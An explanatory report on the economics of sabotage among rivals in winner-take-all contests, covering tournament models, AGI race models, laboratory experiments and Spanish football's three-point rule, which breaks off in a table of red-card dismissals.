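# Sabotage incentives among rivals in winner-take-all technology races

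## What sabotage in a contest is, and when a larger prize makes it pay

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to win prizes awarded for relative performance. Elections, lawsuits, promotions at work, patent races and most sports are contests, because the campaign money, legal fees or years of training are gone whatever the result. Many contests reward several finishers, but in a winner-take-all contest the winner gets all or nearly all of the reward. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularized the phrase in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). They argued that such rewards, long normal in sport and entertainment, had spread to professions such as law and publishing, where a slight edge in performance could bring an enormous difference in income.

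A large prize gives contestants a reason both to work harder and to sabotage their rivals. Economists define sabotage as a deliberate, costly act, legal or illegal, that lowers a rival's performance or chance of winning. A century ago, writers on labour used the word more narrowly, for employees who worked badly on purpose in response to low wages, according to *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature. One of the survey's examples of the modern sense comes from the 1890s, when John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who sold nothing. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

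Most of the theory depends on the prize gap, the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. A contestant who earns 100 for winning and 90 for losing has only 10 at stake.

### Effort, corner-cutting, cheating, espionage and sabotage

Suppose two students are competing for one scholarship. Studying longer is productive effort, work that takes time or other resources and raises a contestant's own performance. Skipping the safety checks and repeat measurements in a chemistry project to finish first is cutting corners, which means gaining speed by putting less into safety or quality, without doing anything to anyone else. Smuggling notes into the exam is cheating, which means breaking the rules to raise one's own performance or the appearance of it. Reading the other student's unpublished proposal and borrowing its central idea is espionage, the taking of a rival's secrets.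 Espionage helps the taker but may leave the proposal as good as it was. Hiding the library's only copy of a book the rival needs is sabotage. Espionage and sabotage are both directed at a rival, and this report calls them interference.

Sabotage, cheating, cutting corners and espionage can overlap. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a heavyweight title fight in which Sonny Liston allegedly treated his gloves with a banned substance that irritated the eyes of Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali. This would have been cheating because it broke the rules, and also sabotage because it hindered his opponent. A runner who takes a forbidden drug cheats without sabotaging anybody. Cutting corners becomes cheating when a binding rule requires the skipped step. A thief who takes the only copy of a rival's notes commits both espionage and sabotage.

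Sabotage can be legal. The soup maker Progresso ran advertisements pointing out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained monosodium glutamate, and Campbell's American soup sales fell by 4 to 5 per cent. The advertisements were lawful and arguably useful to shoppers, but they were sabotage on the economists' definition. A saboteur expects to gain from the damage, which separates sabotage from spite and from punishing somebody who broke a norm. The survey is looser about espionage, since its examples include the Watergate burglary of 1972, whose aim was to get information. Stolen information lowers a rival's performance only if the thief uses it to harm the rival, so a governing body that wants to count incidents of sabotage or espionage has to distinguish the two.

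Much sabotage consists of withholding help, which leaves no trace that an investigator could find. When Microsoft's review system ranked employees against one another, engineers withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead. In a survey of Australian workplaces, the economists Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey found that people were less willing to help their fellow workers where the gains from promotion were high.

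### A worked example with two rivals

The standard model began as a theory of pay. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed that an employer can motivate staff by paying them according to rank, as in a tournament, instead of measuring exactly what each one produces. Ronald Dye pointed out in *The Trouble with Tournaments* (1984) that people paid this way can also raise their rank by making others do worse. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Lazear added sabotage to the theory to explain why personnel managers favour fairly equal pay even though it may disappoint the best workers.

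A small version of the model shows how the size of the prize enters. Two equally able rivals compete. Each one's performance is their own effort *e*, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck, and the better performance wins. Three quantities describe the contest:

- *W* is the prize gap.
- *g* is the effect of one extra unit of performance on the chance of winning. It is large when luck matters little.
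- *qF* is the expected penalty for each unit of sabotage: the chance *q* that somebody catches the saboteur, multiplied by the punishment *F*.

Effort *e* costs *e*²/2. Sabotage *s* costs *ks*²/2 + *qFs*, where *k* measures how hard it is to do damage. Because both costs include a squared term, each additional unit of effort or sabotage costs more than the last.

A unit of effort puts a contestant one unit further ahead, and a unit of sabotage does the same by setting the rival one unit back. Either way the contestant's expected gain is *gW*, so only the costs differ. Each is worth adding until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. The next unit of effort costs *e*, so the contestant stops at *e* = *gW*. The next unit of sabotage costs *ks* + *qF*, so the contestant stops at *s* = (*gW* − *qF*)/*k*, or at zero if that is negative.

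Now put in numbers: *g* = 0.01, *k* = 2 and *qF* = 0.5.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Sabotage if there were no penalty | Expected penalty per unit that would stop sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.75 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the gap from 100 to 200 doubles effort and triples sabotage. The first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, so some effort is always worthwhile. Sabotage carries an expected penalty of 0.5 per unit from the start, so it is not worthwhile at a gap of 50 or less. Above that threshold, sabotage rises from zero and therefore grows proportionally faster than effort. Without the penalty, sabotage would be half of effort at every prize, because both would rise in proportion to *gW*. With it, the mix shifts towards sabotage as the prize rises, because the penalty per unit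 is fixed and so becomes smaller relative to the prize.

The last column matters most for anyone who has to police a contest. To stop sabotage altogether, the expected penalty must reach *gW*, which grows in proportion to the prize. If the punishment is fixed at 10 per unit of sabotage, the chance of catching the saboteur must be at least 5 per cent when the gap is 50 and 20 per cent when it is 200. Above a gap of 1,000, even certain detection would not be enough. An organiser who can take the prize back has an easier task, because the penalty then grows automatically with the prize. But forfeiture applies only to a saboteur who wins, and in a war or a race for a market there may be no organiser to impose it.

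Both rivals sabotage equally, so each still wins half the time, but neither would do better by stopping alone. At a gap of 200, sabotage costs each rival about 0.94 (0.56 to carry out and 0.38 in expected penalties), and each one's performance, apart from luck, is 1.25 instead of 2.

Whether a larger prize still raises total performance depends on *k*. It does when *k* is 2. When *k* is 0.5, sabotage is easier, and at a gap of 100 each rival puts in one unit of effort and loses one to the other's sabotage, for a net result of zero. At a gap of 200, effort rises to 2 and sabotage to 3, so each rival ends up at −1, worse than if they had not competed. Lazear concluded on these grounds that some narrowing of pay is efficient among people whom the employer compares with one another. The argument has limits, because a smaller gap also weakens effort. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), an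 overview of the same literature, notes that narrowing the gap is likely to raise output only where destructive behaviour is already common.

An organiser can also change *k* directly. Lazear suggested keeping contestants physically apart, and observed that the telephone company AT&T, before its break-up, usually chose its president from the subsidiaries. Rivals in the same head office seem to have had too many chances to sabotage one another.

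### The number of rivals, and which one to attack

When a contest has more than two contestants, a saboteur does all the work of undermining a competitor but shares the benefit with everyone else still in the running. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied this problem among lobbyists who can either promote their own cause or undermine a particular competitor. If one of ten equally good contestants knocks another out completely, the saboteur's chance of winning rises from 10 per cent to about 11, while the eight bystanders together gain nearly nine of the victim's ten percentage points. The same act would raise the saboteur's chance from 33 to 50 per cent with three contestants, and from 50 to 100 per cent with two. Productive effort, by contrast, improves a contestant's position against all the others at once. Konrad therefore called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

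A crowded field therefore offers some protection against sabotage, but expensive technology races tend to have few competitors. Naudé and Dimitri's *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models a winner-take-all race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Teams must pay for their research whether or not they win. Naudé and Dimitri found that only the most competitive teams take part, and they thought the number of teams was unlikely to be very large. If they are right, the conditions that make the prize largest also remove the protection that Konrad found in a crowded field.

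Saboteurs usually target the strongest rival. To win, a contestant has to beat the best of the others. If that is nearly always the same competitor, damaging anyone else changes nothing, and all the sabotage effort should go towards that one rival. The game theorist Martin Shubik described a similar logic in 1954 for duels among three people, where the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at him first. Male satin bowerbirds do something similar. They wreck the decorated nests their rivals use to court females, and nests to which a researcher had added extravagant numbers of berries suffered more destruction. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) derived the result for winner-take-all promotions, where the abler members of an organisation attract more attacks. Data from judo championships fit this result.

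Sabotage can undermine a contest held to find the best candidate. According to Hsueh's analysis in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, winner-take-all structures often lead to an equilibrium in which attacks equalise everyone's chance of promotion, so ability no longer matters. When there are several prizes, contestants direct their attacks at weaker opponents because they need to avoid finishing near the bottom, and the ablest are promoted more often.

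The rule about the favourite has exceptions. A leader who is already out of reach is not worth attacking. Oliver Gürtler found that in contests between teams, it can be worthwhile to target the weakest member of the other side. His result assumes that extra contributions to a team bring diminishing returns and that team members depend on one another's work.

Fear of attack also lowers effort when good performance attracts attacks. The worked example cannot show this because sabotage there subtracts a fixed amount and leaves the reward for the next unit of work unchanged, so *e* = *gW* whatever the rival does. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that in a contest with several rounds, players may hold back early to avoid taking a lead that would make them targets later. Some may even damage their own work. The most talented may decline to enter, which leaves the organiser with mediocre contestants.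 One remedy is to keep the interim standings secret so that nobody knows whom to attack, but that is hard to do in a public race with visible results.

### Where the link between prize and sabotage can fail

Lazear's model and most of its successors predict that effort and sabotage both rise with the prize gap, and laboratory contests broadly support this. In Chen's model, however, a larger gap raises productive effort and leaves sabotage unchanged. Chowdhury and Gürtler say this happens only under very restrictive assumptions about production and costs, and Amegashie attributes it to a single assumption of linearity. In Amegashie's own two-stage model of 2012, contestants exert only productive effort until the prize reaches a certain level, beyond which a larger prize increases sabotage and leaves effort unchanged. Whether a larger prize increases effort, sabotage or both therefore depends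 on the assumed shape of the costs, which nobody can determine for a real industry in advance.

Every sabotage model in the survey also assumes that somebody always wins, so the contestants' chances add up to one and whatever a victim loses, the rivals gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this need not hold in a patent race, where the teams may all fail. If two laboratories each have an independent 40 per cent chance of solving a problem, and a coin toss decides the patent when both succeed, each wins 32 per cent of the time and nobody wins 36 per cent of the time. A laboratory that completely ruins its rival's project raises its own chance from 32 to 40 per cent. The victim loses 32 percentage points, but the saboteur gains only eight. The other 24 are cases in which only the victim would have solved the problem, and now nobody does. The motive for sabotage is therefore much weaker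 than in a contest that must have a winner, but the loss to everyone else is greater.

### Races with a choice only between speed and safety

The models that writers on AI policy cite most often cover corner-cutting but not interference with rivals. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds. If it fails, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for all.

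Here, "enmity" plays the role of the prize gap. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus enmity. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds one. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, both choose full safety when enmity is 0.5. When enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

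Risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. Teams that learn they are almost equally capable have the most to gain from skimping on safety.

In that model the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reintroduces luck. Two states compete, and a decisiveness parameter, which plays the same role as *g* in the example above, sets how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. When states know only their own capabilities, or not even those, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the paper shows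 only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost wholly by luck. Greater enmity lowers safety under all three conditions. Prize size and decisiveness thus work in the same direction, as they do in the formula *gW*.

The two papers disagree about the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, openness helps, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States, which could not check, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

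*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a study from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, takes the size of the prize as given and varies the number of competitors. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same industry-wide resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. But *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model in which disaster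 strikes when activity passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make everybody less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently.

These models leave out interference, which changes the advice that follows from them. Having fewer competitors has merit according to Armstrong and colleagues and the Chicago study, and for corner-cutting that may well be right. But Konrad argues that two or three large rivals have far more to gain from damaging one another than twenty small ones do. A regulator who approves a merger to improve safety could therefore strengthen the motive for sabotage, and none of the speed-against-safety models would show this.

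Interference would also change how much safety teams choose. Armstrong and colleagues show that when capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.8, safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the second team damaged the leader's work, or stole enough of it, to cut the lead to 0.5, the leader would lower its safety to 0.5 and the risk would rise to 50 per cent. Sabotage by the leader against the second team would widen the lead, and the leader would then choose more safety. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider either case, but both follow from their formula if a team can change the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that espionage can make secrets impossible to keep, but they treat it as part of states' circumstances, and no state in their model decides to spy.

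One model does let the racers sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, treats the United States and China as players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides adopt a policy of sabotage. That result depends heavily on the choice of game, because the ranking of the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma already determines what the players will do. The basic game therefore cannot show how large the prize would have to be to make sabotage worthwhile, or how likely detection would have to be to deter it.

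## Laboratory contests in which players can damage each other

Hardly anybody records sabotage outside sport, so Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of it. Economists have therefore set up small laboratory contests in which students compete and can pay to lower a rival's score. In most of these contests, each player enters an amount of sabotage on a computer, so the researchers know how much damage each player did and what prize was at stake.

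### Five prize gaps

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran an experiment that closely resembles the worked example above. They put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of four, each with one employer and three workers. At the start of each round, the employer offered a total wage of 300 or 600 Talers (an experimental currency worth half a euro cent each) and chose a gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 Talers between the winner's prize and each loser's. With the low wage and the largest gap, the winner received 228 Talers and each loser 36.

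Each worker then chose an effort level between 0 and 100 and a sabotage level between 0 and 50. Effort raised the worker's own output, and sabotage lowered the output of the other two workers. The computer added a random number between −60 and +60 to each output, and the worker with the highest total won. Every group played 30 rounds.

Players paid *e*²/70 for effort *e* and *s*²/20 for sabotage *s*, so sabotage cost three and a half times as much as the same amount of effort. Harbring and Irlenbusch meant the extra cost to represent the trouble of hiding sabotage, and they added no other penalty. After each round, players saw everyone's output but not who had sabotaged whom. With these costs, the predicted ratio of sabotage to effort is two sevenths, or about 0.29, whatever the prize.

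The table compares the model's predictions with the levels implied by the paper's regression, for groups with the low wage and neutrally worded instructions, halfway through a session.

| Prize gap (Talers) | Effort | Sabotage | Sabotage per unit of effort | Predicted effort | Predicted sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 5.1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 27.9 | 9.4 | 0.34 | 14 | 4 |
| 96 | 34.2 | 10.4 | 0.30 | 28 | 8 |
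| 144 | 38.3 | 11.4 | 0.30 | 42 | 12 |
| 192 | 41.6 | 13.2 | 0.32 | 56 | 16 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap, as Lazear had predicted, but by less than the model predicts. Each extra Taler in the gap added 0.11 units of effort rather than 0.29, and 0.04 units of sabotage rather than 0.08.

Sabotage rose faster than effort when a contest replaced a fixed wage, but not when the prize gap then widened. Moving from a fixed wage to the smallest prize raised effort by about a third and sabotage by more than four fifths. Quadrupling the gap from 48 to 192 raised effort by about half and sabotage by two fifths, so the two grew roughly in step, as the model predicts. Harbring and Irlenbusch's design had no penalty, so they could not test whether sabotage rises faster than effort when the penalty is fixed, as it does in the worked example.

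Employers gained little from offering prizes. Because every unit of sabotage hit two colleagues, output per worker was about 10.5 under a fixed wage, 9 at a prize gap of 48, and 15 at gaps of both 144 and 192. Many employers avoided contests, offering a prize in 59 per cent of rounds, compared with about 85 per cent in a version of the experiment where sabotage was impossible. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman had found something similar in 2008, in contests between two workers who could each destroy the other's entire output. Workers did so less often when the gap was small, and employers chose smaller gaps when sabotage was possible.

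One weakness of the Harbring and Irlenbusch design is that employers set the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. Employers whose groups were prone to sabotage may have avoided large gaps, in which case the results would understate how much a large gap increases sabotage.

### Sabotage for rank alone

The first row of the table shows that workers on a fixed wage still chose some sabotage, even though it cost them money and won them nothing. The wording may partly explain this, because the instructions called the two choices "A" and "B". In another version, Harbring and Irlenbusch referred openly to an employer, employees and "sabotage". Average sabotage then fell from 5.7 to 2.3 under fixed wages, but only from 11.0 to 9.9 under contest pay, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that their result may explain why companies devote so much of their codes of conduct to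 warnings against uncooperative behaviour. But the explicit wording seems to have reduced sabotage mainly where it could not win a prize, so such codes may have the least effect where workers have the most to gain from sabotage.

Another possible reason is that people like to come first. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested this with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon by offering no money for winning. The students decoded numbers into letters for two minutes at a time, in groups of three that changed every period, and received one euro per period however much they did. They could also read a magazine instead, as someone who cared only about money would have done.

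Students who saw only their own results decoded an average of 23.2 numbers per period. When students also saw how their group ranked, the average rose to 28.8. Another set of students saw the ranking and could then pay five cents a point to anonymously lower the scores of the other two members of their group. These students decoded an average of only 25.5 numbers, and sabotage by some of them lowered the average final score to 25.1.

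Sabotage did little direct damage, about 0.4 points per person. The loss of work was about eight times as large, with students who could sabotage one another decoding 3.3 fewer numbers than students who could only see the ranking. Those who never sabotaged anyone reduced their effort even when nobody had attacked them, which Charness and colleagues attributed to the hostile environment. Students did no work at all in 0.6 per cent of cases when they could only see the ranking, and in 8.2 per cent when they could also sabotage one another, which was about the same as with no ranking.

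In the same experiment, some students could pay five cents a point to add output they had not produced to their own score. The rules permitted this, so it was only a stand-in for cheating, but it falsified the ranking as cheating would. These students decoded 28.1 numbers, hardly fewer than with an honest ranking, and their purchases raised the average final score to 29.0, so an organiser who looked only at the scores would have noticed nothing wrong. Students were less likely to sabotage people from their own school than outsiders, but more likely to inflate their own scores when competing with schoolmates.

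Nobody in this experiment could win money, so it provides little evidence of how much the desire for rank adds to the motive for sabotage when a large prize is at stake. But it shows that abolishing the prize does not remove that motive if the organiser still publishes the ranking.

### Less work because of expected sabotage

Office sabotage is usually subtler than deleting a colleague's work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied one such form, unfair assessment. In sessions of eight, 160 American students spent half an hour completing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes produced by each of the other seven and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, hired by the researchers and with no stake in the result, also counted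 and rated the envelopes.

Some students earned a piece rate of one dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the piece rate and competed for a $25 bonus, and one of the experimenters was the only judge. In the last version, both the piece rate and the bonus depended on an average of the experimenter's and the seven rivals' assessments.

| Payment | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the rivals |
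|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate only | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, experimenter judges | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, rivals help to judge | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus made people work harder when their rivals had no part in judging the work, but when rivals helped to judge, people produced less than they did under the piece rate. The employer would therefore have paid the $25 bonus for less work. Rivals also undercounted each person's output by about two envelopes. Nearly half of that bias appeared even when rivals' judgments had no effect on anybody's pay, although the evidence for this is weak. Carpenter and colleagues interpret it as an emotional response to competition, and it is consistent with the taste for rank that Charness and colleagues found.

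Participants tended to undercount the output of rivals who were ahead of them. A rival who had completed four more envelopes than the person counting could expect credit for about three more. Theories of sabotage against the favourite predict this pattern, and it appeared here even though participants were free to treat every rival alike. Unfair quality ratings were less selective, and even a rival with exactly the same output as the rater lost about 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1. A low rating is easier to defend than a wrong count because handwriting is partly a matter of taste. Without the letter carrier's ratings, nobody could have told sabotage from strict standards.

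In a survey at the end of each session, only 60 per cent of those whose rivals helped to judge said they had expected an accurate report of their output, compared with almost 90 per cent of all participants. Once Carpenter and colleagues allowed for these answers, the shortfall in production disappeared, and they concluded that people had worked less because they expected sabotage. The timing of the survey weakens this conclusion somewhat, because the students answered after they had judged one another, and those who had just undercounted a rival's envelopes had reason to suspect their rivals of doing the same.

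The effect on effort is still hard to dismiss, because Charness and colleagues also found it with a different task and no prize. Both experiments suggest that measuring sabotage only by its visible damage may miss the larger loss, which is the work people decided not to do.

### How many rivals there are, and what contestants know about them

Konrad's argument that sabotage is worth less in a crowded field has rarely been tested. In an experiment published in 2008, Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number of workers and found almost no effect on behaviour. This does not count against Konrad, because the theory behind their design predicted the same sabotage in small and large groups. In a contest of their type, the effect of one more unit of sabotage on the chance of winning depends only on how widely luck varies. When luck ranges over 120 points, as in their later experiment, that effect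 is 1/120 however many people compete.

*Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024), from the University of Mannheim, provides a better test. It analyses the choices of 195 people who competed for 18 euros in groups of up to five. Contestants started each round with 200 points, worth 18 euros, which they could spend on effort or sabotage. A contestant's performance was effort divided by one plus the total sabotage received, and the chance of winning was the contestant's share of the group's total performance. For players who care only about money, the model predicts that effort falls from 50 points with two contestants to 32 with five, while sabotage falls from 49 to about 8.

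Sabotage fell as the group grew, as Konrad had argued, but less steeply than the model predicts. People sabotaged less than predicted in groups of two and more than predicted in groups of three, four or five. The excess matters because each person in a larger group suffers the combined sabotage of all the others. Stäbler concluded that sabotage is not necessarily limited to small groups and advised against adding contestants as a remedy. He suggested that people either enjoy beating a larger field more or get some satisfaction from harming others. Participants who scored higher on a separate test of spite did sabotage more.

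Unlike the saboteurs in Konrad's model, Stäbler's contestants could not choose a victim. Each unit of sabotage hit every rival at once, so the experiment had no untouched bystanders, on whom Konrad's argument depends, and a spiteful player did more harm for the same money in a larger group. A saboteur who has to pick one victim out of five may well be more reluctant than Stäbler's contestants were.

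Stäbler's main question was whether an organiser should tell contestants how many rivals they have. Each group member had a 25 or 75 per cent chance of entering a given round, and contestants either knew the number of entrants or had to guess. On average, hiding the number changed neither effort nor sabotage in most settings. But it raised the group's total performance by about 30 per cent where a contestant had at least a 6 per cent chance of being the only entrant. Contestants who know they are alone have little reason to work, but if the number is hidden they keep working, and there is nobody to sabotage them. When the chance of being alone was only 0.4 per cent, hiding the number made no difference. Hiding it is therefore of little use in a race whose entrants already know they have competition.

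Sabotage falls when contestants cannot see who is ahead, according to research that Stäbler cites, including a 2013 study by Oliver Gürtler and co-authors. But hiding the standings also removes the motivation that a ranking provides. In the French experiment, people decoded more numbers with a ranking than without one, and a little of that gain remained even when they could sabotage each other.

### Visibility and revenge

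Players who can be identified as saboteurs have to consider how the others will react. In 2007, Christine Harbring, Bernd Irlenbusch, Matthias Kräkel and Reinhard Selten studied contests in which players could sabotage a particular rival. Stäbler cites the experiment as evidence that identifying saboteurs reduces sabotage. Charness and colleagues cite it for the risk that a known saboteur provokes retaliation. The two readings are compatible if fear of retaliation deters players, but then the deterrent works only until someone commits the first act of sabotage.

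Friedel Bolle, Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo designed an experiment on vendettas, in which players could take turns harming each other. Charness and colleagues report that vendettas broke out frequently, even between players who had started with equal amounts of money and had nothing to gain. In experiments by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, two players could destroy each other's money but gained nothing by doing so. Up to 40 per cent were willing to do it, particularly when they could hide it.

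Most of the sabotage experiments are designed to rule out targeted revenge. Charness and colleagues reshuffled the groups after every period and kept saboteurs anonymous. Stäbler kept the groups together but withheld identities and showed the results in random order, partly to limit retaliation. These precautions make the effect of the prize easier to isolate. They also remove the threat of targeted revenge, which rivals outside the laboratory have to consider because two firms or states usually meet again and suspect who was responsible.

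Communication can reduce sabotage among people who will interact again. In one version of their experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch let the employer and the three workers exchange messages that everyone in the group could read. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, and effort rose from 34 to 44. Much of this change came from agreements to avoid a contest. Employers offered the high fixed wage in almost half of all rounds, and workers put in effort in return. Where a prize remained, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 8.2. In the last round, when players had no future cooperation to protect, communication no longer affected effort or sabotage.

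### Small stakes and permitted sabotage

The prizes in these experiments were small. The largest prize gap that Harbring and Irlenbusch offered was worth 96 cents a round. Stäbler offered a larger prize of 18 euros, but participants were paid their average earnings from three rounds chosen at random out of 35. Carpenter and colleagues compared a $25 bonus with no bonus, so they measured the effect of offering a prize but did not test a larger one.

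More seriously, nobody in these four experiments risked punishment. Players paid a known price for each unit of sabotage, or nothing for an unfair assessment. One can treat the price as a substitute for the expected penalty, as Stäbler does in his model, but a certain charge of a few cents may feel very different from a small chance of losing a career or going to prison. The experiments don't show how much detection would be needed to stop sabotage at a given prize, which is the question in the last column of the worked example.

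In three of the four experiments, the researchers offered sabotage as an ordinary choice, so participants could reasonably think they were playing the game as intended. Only the students with the envelopes had to misreport something they had seen. Their most profitable choice was to report a count of zero envelopes for every rival. Of about 280 counts in the sessions where misreporting could earn them money, nine were zero and somewhat under half were accurate. Most of these students stopped well short of the most profitable lie for $25, but the experiment did not test whether a larger sum would have weakened their restraint.

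## Football and judo: a larger prize and a cheaper foul

Unlike the laboratory contests, professional sport has high stakes and punishes sabotage. Governing bodies also change the rewards and penalties from time to time, for everyone and on a known date. This creates a natural experiment, because economists can compare how contestants behave before and after the change. Palacios-Huerta (2025) argues in *The beautiful dataset* that economists have undervalued sports data, which record experts competing for high stakes under exact rules and in full view.

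In 1995 the Spanish football league began awarding three points for a win instead of two, which gave some teams more to gain from sabotaging their opponents. In 2009 judo's governing body let fighters receive their first minor penalty without a disadvantage, which weakened the deterrent to sabotage but didn't change the medals at stake.

### What the third point changed

Spanish league football used to award two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, raised the reward for a win to three points for the 1994 World Cup and extended the change to league competitions from 1995. English football had made the same change in 1981. The aim was to encourage attacking play and increase scoring.

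The reform lowered the value of a draw from half a win to a third. Awarding three points for a win and one and a half for a draw would have changed nothing, because points matter for deciding a team's place in the standings. The table shows what the next goal is worth at different scores, measured in wins and assuming nobody scores again.

| Score | Effect of the next goal | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
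|---|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | Conceding turns a win into a draw | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Level | Scoring turns a draw into a win | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Level | Conceding turns a draw into a defeat | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One goal behind | Scoring turns a defeat into a draw | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A level team now had more to gain from scoring and less to lose from conceding, so FIFA had reason to expect more attacks. But a team with a one-goal lead stood to lose more if the other side equalised, and it could protect that lead by defending fairly or by fouling. An equaliser had become less valuable to a team that was behind.

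Sabotage is hard to define in football. A fair tackle lowers a rival's performance, so it could count under the economists' broad definition, but defending is a normal part of the game. Researchers therefore count only obstruction that breaks the rules, which they measure by fouls, yellow cards (formal warnings) and red cards. A red card, or a second yellow in the same match, sends a player off and leaves the team a player short.

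These counts leave out anything the referee misses, and sometimes the victim of the sabotage gets the card. In the 2006 World Cup final, the Italian defender Marco Materazzi provoked France's Zinedine Zidane, who attacked him and was sent off, leaving France with ten men. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, call this a successful act of sabotage by Italy.

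### More attacks, more fouls and no more goals

Fouls might have become more common in Spain after 1995 for reasons unrelated to points, such as stricter referees or a fashion for rougher play. To account for this, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, followed the same teams in a second competition whose incentives had not changed.

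Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected competition from the change in the affected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fouls per match rose from 30 to 35 in the league and from 30 to 32 in the other competition. The estimated effect of the third point would be three extra fouls per match, the league's increase of five minus the other competition's increase of two. The estimate is valid only if fouling would have changed equally in both competitions without the reform.

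Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams attacked more and sabotaged more, but scoring did not change. Palacios-Huerta's *Tras la senda de Galileo* (2019) lists the measures behind this result. Shots at goal, corner kicks, fouls and yellow cards all became more frequent. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. The worked example had a similar result when sabotage was easy, because the extra damage offset all the extra effort.

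Teams that sabotaged more also drew fewer spectators when they played away, and Garicano and Palacios-Huerta concluded that the reform had reduced attendance. A visiting team that fouled heavily therefore reduced its hosts' ticket revenue as well as hurting them on the pitch, and it had little reason to consider the lost revenue.

The second competition may be an imperfect comparison, since players can carry habits from one to the other. If the third point made them rougher everywhere, the method would understate its effect. Varela-Quintana, del Corral and Prieto-Rodriguez instead compared whole leagues, the Italian and French with the German and Spanish, and used line-ups and cards to examine whether the rule makes home teams in particular more defensive. Habits that carry over are less of a problem in that design, but it assumes that football develops in the same way in all four countries.

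### Red cards for teams in the lead

Del Corral and colleagues studied the most heavily punished offences, those that lead to a red card. They used referees' reports on Spanish first-division matches in 1994/95, the last season with two points for a win, and 1995/96, the first with three. The reports gave the minute of every goal and dismissal, so they could tell whether the offender's team was winning, level or losing at the time.

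| State of the match for the offender's team | Dismissals per match, 1994/95 | Dismissals per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
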